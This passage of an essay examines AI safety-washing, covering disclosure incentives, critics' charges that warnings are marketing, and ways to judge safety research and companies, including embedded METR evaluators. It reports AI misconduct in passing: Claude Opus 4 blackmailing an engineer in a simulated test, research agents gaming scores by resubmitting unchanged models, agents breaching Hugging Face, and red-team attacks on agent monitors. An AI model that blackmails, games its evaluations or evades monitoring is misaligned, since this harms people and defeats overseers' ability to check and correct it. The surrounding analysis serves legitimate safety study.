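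The invented numbers also don't reflect how hard some claims about AI are to check. Auditors can discover that a company hid a test result, but they may never discover that its models were more likely to cause a catastrophe than it claimed. The chance of exposing that kind of false claim could be close to zero, and no plausible fine, including the penalties available under consumer law, would be large enough to make up for that.

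### When punishment leads to silence

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell built a mathematical model of a related problem in *Greenwash* (2011). In the model, a company knows more about its environmental record than outsiders do and chooses what to disclose. An activist group may audit the company, and punishes it if it has disclosed only the good parts of its record. More pressure from activists reduces greenwashing, but it also leads some companies to disclose less.

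An invented AI example shows how this can happen. A developer has one good test result and one bad one. Publishing only the good result is worth 10 to it, and publishing both is worth 3. Publishing neither is worth 5, because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company had a bad result or never ran the tests. The chance of an audit is 30 percent:

| What the company publishes | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 20 |
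|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the good result** | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| **Neither result** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Both results** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the larger penalty, the company publishes nothing. This removes the misleading impression but also withholds a true and useful test result. Penalties would lead to candour only if companies benefited more from it than from silence. Customers could create that incentive by assuming the worst of companies that publish nothing, and legislators could do so by making publication compulsory.

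Public criticism of AI companies can also encourage cosmetic safety, since it tends to fall hardest on those that disclose most. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) attacks Anthropic as a hypocrite and cites a figure that Anthropic itself had published: in an extreme simulated test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. A developer that never ran such a test has no figure for critics to quote. Similarly, OpenAI's card for Astra supplied most of the evidence that critics used against the launch, and Florida's lawyers have used candid warnings as exhibits.

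Share sales partly solve this problem, because every company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks. But readers can still penalise a company for being candid. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risk factors, while its rival SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's longer section could mean that its business is more dangerous or that it describes its risks more frankly, and readers can't tell which from the page counts.

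Bad results still deserve full criticism. A critic who finds one in a system card can say which company published it and ask that company's rivals for their own results.

### Vaintrob's four harms

Cosmetic safety also has victims who never dealt with the company. Vaintrob lists four harms, which she thinks safety-washing shares with greenwashing.

Three of the problems with safety-washing (confusion, accidental harm and false security) come from people believing the wrong thing. A student might spend a doctorate on raising a truthfulness score that would have risen anyway as models got larger. Someone might invest in a company without knowing it is dangerous, or a government might put off preparing for an accident.

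The fourth harm is a weaker incentive to improve. If a label alone wins public approval, a company has no need to pay for what the label describes. This is worst when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half of all developers spend 6 per sale on real safety work and the other half spend 1 on cosmetic work. Buyers would pay 8 extra for real safety and nothing extra for the cosmetic kind. Since they can't tell which is which, they offer the average, 4. Developers doing real safety work then lose 2 on every sale, while those doing cosmetic work make 3.

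Careful developers then cut back or leave the market. Buyers eventually realise that most claims are empty and stop paying extra for any of them. They were willing to pay 8 for something that costs 6 to make, yet nobody sells it to them. This happens even though no buyer in the example was foolish and the careful developers did nothing wrong.

A trustworthy label would fix this, and Vaintrob suggests outside certification, though she warns that companies might game it. One of her readers, who had written a report on the Fair Trade movement, said that when large companies joined the movement, its standards seemed to weaken and laxer rival certificates multiplied. The reader offered this only as weak evidence about AI and still thought that developers needed to be involved in decisions about safety. Certificates help buyers only if companies can't choose the easiest one to get.

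### The dispute over warnings as marketing

Most safety-washing makes a product seem less dangerous than it is, but in 2026 critics accused AI companies of profiting from the message that their technology might be terribly dangerous.

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for ways to slow frontier AI development worldwide. Anthropic proposed a coordinated suspension, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that both companies also released new flagship models and filed for share sales in the same fortnight. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, told reporters that the talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*).

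The argument drew much more attention on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the posts' audience at 100 million people within two days.

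Coxon anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports his explanation of why they keep building it. He said many staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but felt bound to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. He called that a "hubristic gamble" and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

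Anthropic's leaders did not dispute much of this. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Elon Musk first called the resignation part of a "psy op", then endorsed the call for caution. Wilcox writes that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. People who want to be heard often hire publicists, so even if this is correct, it has no bearing on whether his account was true.

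Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He wanted leading developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training, and to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also called for government regulation. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found these remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining itself. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the later prospectus, that Anthropic accepts the evaluators but refuses to slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to hold back new advanced models counts against that conclusion, though both men wrote before it.

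### What the critics say the companies gain

One accusation is that warning about a model's dangers advertises its power, since a model that could bring down the internet must be very good at writing software. In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April column in The Straits Times, Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. She also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting weaknesses makes an argument more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. Olson admits that she can't judge Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model without seeing inside it. Three months after her column, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so at least the warnings about hacking ability were not just marketing.

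Other critics think the companies want rules that hurt their rivals. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading firms were building "a wall or a moat" and citing safety as the reason. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee suspects that they want the government to ban competing open models, many of which are Chinese and much cheaper. David Sacks, formerly Trump's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering for a similar purpose. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for pacing was "very suspicious", but she also believes the companies have genuine safety concerns.

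Critics also complain that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Sarah Shoker made this point about military AI, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, has argued that "the real danger is not in the future". Daniel Kokotajlo makes almost the opposite objection. He thinks the catastrophic danger is real and that the companies' talk uses up the political will to prevent it. Both objections could accurately describe where attention goes, but they conflict over where it should go.

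The companies reply that they asked for rules long before these share sales. OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the "rate of growth in AI capability", so the idea of pacing predates its filing by about three years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay for laws requiring developers to disclose more about their safety work. Both companies have also halted work to their own disadvantage, as in OpenAI's training pauses. This record weakens the argument from timing, but the conflict of interest remains, because a leading company could already have wanted rules that burdened its rivals in 2023.

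### Does commercial benefit show insincerity?

Commercial benefit is poor evidence of insincerity, because sincere and insincere companies both issue warnings that help them. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If both kinds of company would issue a profitable warning nine times in ten, hearing one should not change that estimate. But if the warning would lose the company money, and a sincere company would issue it six times in ten and a bluffing company one time in ten, hearing it should raise the estimated chance of sincerity from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

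Candour is most telling when it goes against a company's interests. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is hard to explain as advertising. On 11 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with [AI] safety". That does not fit the theory that the company was stirring up fear to sell its shares, though he may have had other reasons to wait.

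If warnings of danger are good marketing, Anthropic's prospectus should contain the most of them, because it was written to sell shares. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, found plenty, alongside a claim that AI offers "potentially decisive influence" over much of human life. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company's warnings for years, thought the filing played the danger down and made Anthropic sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the company's advisers believed that fear would put investors off. That would count against the theory that the warnings are marketing, but it would also be a reason to worry that investors were given a milder account of the danger than the public was.

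A sincere warning can still be wrong, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of a company's safeguards by its sincerity. Amodei may be sincere about agents taking over the internet, and Anthropic may still be unable to contain its own agents. Such a warning is not safety-washing by itself, because it is a claim about danger rather than safety work. It becomes part of a misleading safety claim when a company presents its fear as proof that it is the one to trust with the technology.

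## How to judge a research contribution

An outsider can judge a safety paper without knowing its authors' motives. What matters is whether the work reduces a risk by more than ordinary progress in AI would have, and the paper itself often contains much of the evidence. Six questions help a reader find it:

1. Which risk does the work reduce, and by what path?
2. Would the next, more capable model have solved the problem anyway?
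3. Would a product team have done the work regardless?
4. Does the safety gain survive a comparison between equally capable models?
5. What result would have counted as failure?
6. Does the work also speed up capabilities?

A good explanation of how research would improve safety includes each step. Suppose a paper presents a cheaper way to monitor AI agents. This doesn't make any model safer by itself, but developers might monitor more agents if it cost less, and would then catch more attacks early. A reader can question either step, for example by asking whether cost is what stops developers from monitoring. If a paper's only claim is that it will make AI "more trustworthy", readers have no specific steps to question.

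A product team would probably have fixed a fault that customers notice, such as invented facts, even without the research. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, so a product team is less likely to fix that. But research that would be unlikely to happen otherwise can also be unlikely to help anyone, because a company may never adopt a method that makes its product worse.

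Researchers should be able to say before an experiment what results would show that their method had failed. If a paper reports that three safety scores rose and three fell, and concludes that the method is promising, readers can fairly ask whether any result would have led to a different conclusion.

### The X-Risk Sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that authors answer questions like these about their own work. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently limit humanity's potential. The paper's form, the X-Risk Sheet, has 15 questions. Eight are about how the work might make advanced AI systems safer in the long term, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for uncertainties.

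The form is partly a response to what Hendrycks and Mazeika call capabilities externalities, gains in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They wanted researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capability and show that safety had improved more than it would have by default, though they did not regard capabilities as bad in themselves. One question on the form requires authors to argue against their own work by naming a way it could hasten general capabilities or a catastrophe.

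Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, including two of their own, and some of their answers are candid. One of their papers introduced text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. On its sheet, they disclosed that they had made a popular software library generate text more efficiently, which contributed slightly to capabilities. Another sheet covers adversarial training, which trains image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures to make them harder to fool. There they conceded that the method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures and required more computation, so most classifiers in real use didn't use it.

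Two questions help predict whether more capable models would solve a problem anyway. The first is whether people can already do the task. Nobody can find a trojan (a hidden behaviour planted in a neural network) just by looking at the network, so a model that only matched human ability would not automatically find it either. The second is whether general cognitive ability or education predicts the skill in people. It does for answering science questions, but a knowledgeable person is not necessarily honest. Both questions are only rough guides, and measured scores should override them.

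Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it "simplistic" to demand that every paper reduce a risk directly. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, such as commercial pressure or expensive safety features, and the sheet has a separate question for work on these causes. Including this question is fairer to indirect work, but it also makes almost any paper easier to justify, as one of Scholl's readers complained.

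Later in 2022, the organisers of a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk. But the sheet does not seem to have become a routine part of safety papers. By 2024 both of its creators had joined the study by Ren and colleagues, which describes their earlier paper as "a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis" and relies on measured correlations instead. Those correlations describe benchmarks, so a reader assessing a single paper still needs something like the sheet.

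### Holding capability fixed

Suppose that across existing models, a safety score rises by 0.8 points for each point of general capability. A team announces a new training method that raises a model's safety score by 15 points. It also raises the model's capability by 15 points, so capability alone predicts a safety gain of 12:

unexplained gain = 15 − (0.8 × 15) = 3

At most 3 of the 15 points are therefore a candidate for differential safety progress.

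The calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line and still holds for the new model, which may be more capable than any of the old ones. It also assumes that the capability score captures everything about general ability that affects the safety score. Finally, it treats the 0.8 as the effect of capability alone. If the developers of the stronger models had also done more safety work, capability would account for less than 12 points and the method for more than 3.

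The 3 points could easily be noise. If the true slope were 1.0, capability would predict the whole gain, whereas a slope of 0.6 would leave 6 points unexplained. Individual models also vary, and if they typically land 4 points above or below the line, a model 3 points above it is unremarkable. The test adds error too. If the score is the percentage of 400 questions that a model answers safely, and each model answered its own random sample of questions, the margin of error on a rise from 55 to 70 would be about 7 points either way.

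Researchers would do better to avoid the calculation. They can train the same starting model several times with the new method and several times without it, then check that both groups end up equally capable. Any consistent difference in safety then comes from the method. But even a genuine 3-point gain in safety would not show whether the team had reduced risk overall, because the method also made the model 15 points more capable.

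### An automated safety researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, came out of an Anthropic research programme in August 2026 and does much better on these questions than the invented method. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used the score to plan the next attempt. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours.

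The models they trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind of failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method clearly fails, with a score of zero, if even one benchmark does not improve. For example, a method that closed 50, 50 and 0 percent of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 33 percent but a geometric mean of 0.

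The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods mostly worked in Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Greater capability probably does not explain these gains. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher or train on benchmark data, and every method had the same computing budget. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. Ordinary progress seems especially unlikely to have fixed deception, since the agents worked on MASK, where larger models tended to lie more.

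The check on capabilities was weaker than it sounds, because it usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports in an appendix that instruction-following got worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Two of those five were jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is reading. Worse instruction-following might explain some of the safety gain on these two, since a model that follows instructions less well may also follow fewer harmful ones.

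In its public summary, Anthropic says Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". That claim is overstated, given the decline reported in the appendix. The version with the appendix says only that the methods "largely" preserved capability, and its title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic's summary warns that the methods may have harmed capabilities nobody measured, but it omits the measured decline.

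The comparison with people also needs care. The researchers asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures those ideas covered. But people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and people closing 20 percent, but the figure for people is the average of six proposals. The fairer comparison, given in the text, is that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Both Anthropic and Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct contest.

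In a more ambitious test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. A company's full alignment training has to address many others.

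Much remains unknown about risk outside the tests. The unseen benchmarks were deliberately close to the ones the agents worked on. The unseen deception benchmarks, for example, tested whether a model lies under pressure, not whether it lies when told to. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents of this kind also cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded them. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. A future agent that hid its reasoning might be harder to catch.

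Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a more serious problem with automating alignment research. Even if no AI system sabotages the work, the results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was aligned. They think this is most likely on tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues chose problems with ready-made tests partly to avoid this difficulty, so their success is little evidence of whether agents could be trusted with the harder tasks.

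The study could also speed up capabilities. Anthropic has published the agents' software, and someone could use a similar system to improve results on a mathematics benchmark instead of a deception benchmark. The researchers would have to tick the X-Risk Sheet's box for work that facilitates research or recursive self-improvement. They acknowledge that capability may improve faster than alignment because feedback on capability is easier to get. The study is still good evidence of differential progress on ten measured behaviours in small models, but much weaker evidence that automated research will keep powerful systems safe.

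### Where the questions mislead

An outsider who relied on these questions would undervalue basic research. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several papers, including one that proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI agent's best strategy often involves gaining power. The proof didn't make any model safer, and it produced no safety score to compare between equally capable models. Its value lies in what later researchers might do with it, such as building methods that limit power-seeking. For such work, it is better to ask which later experiments or safeguards it makes possible, and to accept that the answer may take years to check. Researchers should still describe the benefit as a possibility.

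The questions can also lead a reader to undervalue work that improves both safety and capability. Suppose one method adds 3 points of safety with no gain in capability, but it is so expensive that only one developer in ten uses it. Another adds 3 points of safety beyond what its capability gain would predict and also makes products better, so every developer adopts it. Averaged across developers, the first adds 0.3 points and the second adds 3. A reader who rejected anything that helped capabilities would choose the first. The second might still be worse overall if the extra capability does enough harm, so the reader would have to estimate that harm.

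The opposite error is to approve of a benchmark because it is unrelated to capability. Suppose a company measures how often its chatbot ends an answer with a safety warning. More capable models may be no more likely to do this, and the company could train its chatbot to raise the rate from 10 to 90 percent without making it more capable. The whole gain would still appear in the fixed-capability comparison. But if users skip the warnings, nobody is safer, and a reader would discover this only by asking which harm the warnings prevent.

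## How to judge a company

Readers can check a paper's claims against its data, but to judge a company they have to rely on its statements, promises and decisions, and on occasional outside reports. For each piece of evidence, it helps to ask how much more likely it would be if the company took safety seriously than if its safety work were cosmetic.

### How far a signal should move a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be serious or cosmetic. If S is the share of serious companies that would send a particular signal, and C is the share of cosmetic companies that would, then after seeing the signal the outsider should believe:

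chance that the company is serious = S / (S + C)

With invented numbers, a statement of principles and a costly act, such as opening all test logs to outside investigators, have very different effects:

| Signal | Serious companies that send it | Cosmetic companies that send it | Belief if the company sends it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement of principles** | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
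| **Costly act** | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The statement barely changes the outsider's mind because nearly every company has one. Half of the serious companies don't perform the costly act either, so its absence is a reason for doubt but far from proof that a company is pretending.

Outsiders should count ten statements of principles as little more than one signal, because a company that can write one can write the other nine too. If the statements were independent of one another, they would raise an outsider's belief that the company is serious about safety from 50 to about 76 percent.

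Timing matters too, because a cosmetic company would hardly ever cancel a finished model in a quiet year. After a scandal, perhaps 80 percent of serious companies and 40 percent of cosmetic ones would do it, so cancelling would raise the belief that a company is serious to only 67 percent. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so the decision is weaker evidence of seriousness than it would have been in the spring.

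All these percentages are guesses, since nobody has a list of companies known to be serious or cosmetic. The exercise is still useful because it involves asking both whether a serious company would have acted this way and whether a cosmetic one would. A company's admirers tend to ask only the first question, and its critics only the second. The exercise covers only a company's motives, not whether its safeguards work.

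### Costly signals in *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes such signals as pledges or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or monetary harm. The three wrote mainly for governments that might misread one another's plans, but they also looked at companies.

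The report distinguishes four types:

| Type | When the sender pays | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Promising to test every model before release |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Building a testing facility |
| **Installment costs** | Again and again, for as long as the commitment lasts | Letting outsiders verify its work every year |
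| **Reducible costs** | At the start, though it may earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

With its old pledge to pause, Anthropic tried to bind itself, but this worked poorly because the company could rewrite the policy. Installment costs are more informative over time because the company must decide each year whether to keep paying them.

CSET's researchers compared how OpenAI and Anthropic released their first chatbots. OpenAI had published a frank system card with GPT-4, but the researchers thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had drowned out that signal by pushing competitors to rush out their own products. Anthropic had held back its model Claude until other companies had released something similar, giving up early revenue to avoid speeding up the race. The researchers saw this as a costly signal of restraint, but said few people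 had noticed it because Anthropic explained the decision in the middle of a long document.

Sam Altman objected to the paper. The New York Times reported that he reprimanded Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, because he thought the paper's criticism was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner's board seat was a conflict of interest, though board members more often have a reason to flatter their own company.

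The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay cost or whether Claude was ready to compete. A small company with few customers also has less to lose by waiting than one whose investors expect a return. The comparison rests on a couple of decisions by each company, and their leaders have since faced much stronger commercial pressure. Anthropic has now dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI has withheld a finished model. A reader who relied only on the 2023 comparison would have expected quite different behavior from both companies.

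### The AI Safety Index

An index can cover far more than a few decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathers evidence, mostly from public documents and a questionnaire for the companies, and a panel of outside experts grades it. The edition of July 2026 gave these results:

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
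|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| **Meta** | D+ | 1.32 | D | D- | F | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F | D |
| **xAI** | F | 0.65 | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F | D- |
| **Mistral** | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | D- |

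The other three domains are risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability.

Anthropic's first place means only that it scored higher than the other companies. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophes that frontier developers say they fear. Letter grades can also make small differences in score look bigger. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

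The index is useful for spotting changes in what companies promise. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development. A customer reading one company's current policy would probably miss these changes.

The AI Safety Index is much worse at detecting what companies do in private. The 2026 edition, published days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment. The reviewers could hardly have known how poorly OpenAI isolated its tests, because the company had published nothing that revealed it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

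A company can also raise its score on an index of this kind by publishing more documents. All three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing. Suppose a company with a D in that domain, worth 1.0, writes enough policies and reports to earn a B+, worth 3.3. If the six domains count equally, its overall score rises by 2.3/6, or about 0.38, which is roughly one step, such as from C to C+, even though its models are no safer. The higher grade would be evidence of openness, not of lower risk, but the documents may still be worth having, since outsiders can't check a company that publishes nothing.

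Companies object that evaluators can also give them too little credit. Google DeepMind said the July 2025 edition did not take into account all of its safety work. The complaint is partly fair, because a company that keeps its security measures confidential may get no credit for them, as also happened in the scoring of the White House commitments. But outsiders can't credit work they can't see, and the company can answer the questionnaire or show the work to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

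The institute also has its own views. In 2023 it organised a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it organised another for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely would care less about an F for existential safety, but could still use the grades for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta on current harms, although Meta ranks above both overall.

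### Proposals for independent audits

Auditors could check company claims that the people compiling an index have to take on trust. Miles Brundage, who formerly led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, founded an institute called AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier developers. Its January 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, calls for outsiders to verify companies' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. They would examine a company's practices as well as its models.

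AVERI proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how thoroughly auditors checked a company. At the lowest, auditors have limited access and depend heavily on what the company tells them, as many outside testers do today. At the highest, they would check thoroughly enough for governments to rely on the results in a treaty. A company could pass a low-level audit because it is safe or because the auditors saw too little to find the problem, so a certificate that omits the level would be easy to misuse.

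A day before its arrangement with Anthropic became public, the outside evaluator METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews matter because employees may be reluctant to describe an ignored warning in front of a manager.

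### METR's staff inside Anthropic

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what Anthropic thinks evaluators need, including expertise in how tests go wrong and independence from the company they evaluate, which rules out owning its shares. Anthropic began to put part of this into practice on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

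METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when they really matter, after internal approval. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

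The publication terms are unusually strong. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or the company's reputation.

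Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Those in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. So when a company says outside experts reviewed its work, readers should find out which terms applied.

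Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, while METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and thinks the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

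Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Money may be a smaller problem, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But an organisation that studies frontier models needs access to them, and might soften a criticism, even unconsciously, to keep that access.

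OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research was smaller. One employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment, and METR announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same with part of Anthropic's monitoring in March, with a similar result. Both companies let METR publish the unfavourable results, which is better evidence than a promise to do so.

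### What METR has been able to publish

METR had criticised Anthropic in print before METR staff began working inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether the company's February 2026 risk report gives enough information, whether its analysis is rigorous, and whether METR agrees with its claims. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also judged five of the company's redactions individually.

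A larger test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

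Access to the company's files clearly improved METR's estimate. The system card for one Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not released. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up by the same amount as its individual employees.

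But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this project, the company could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the October terms give it. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a real safety concern, but a company protecting its lead would say the same thing. He added that the project had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate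 from them, so the heavy redactions do not show how the October terms will work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

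Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Readers would have found "not yet" more reassuring than the private text. Only an evaluator who had read both versions and could publish the comparison was able to point this out. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic notified the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, though not necessarily because of METR.

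### Ranking the evidence

From weakest to strongest, outsiders can rank the evidence about a company roughly like this:

| | Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
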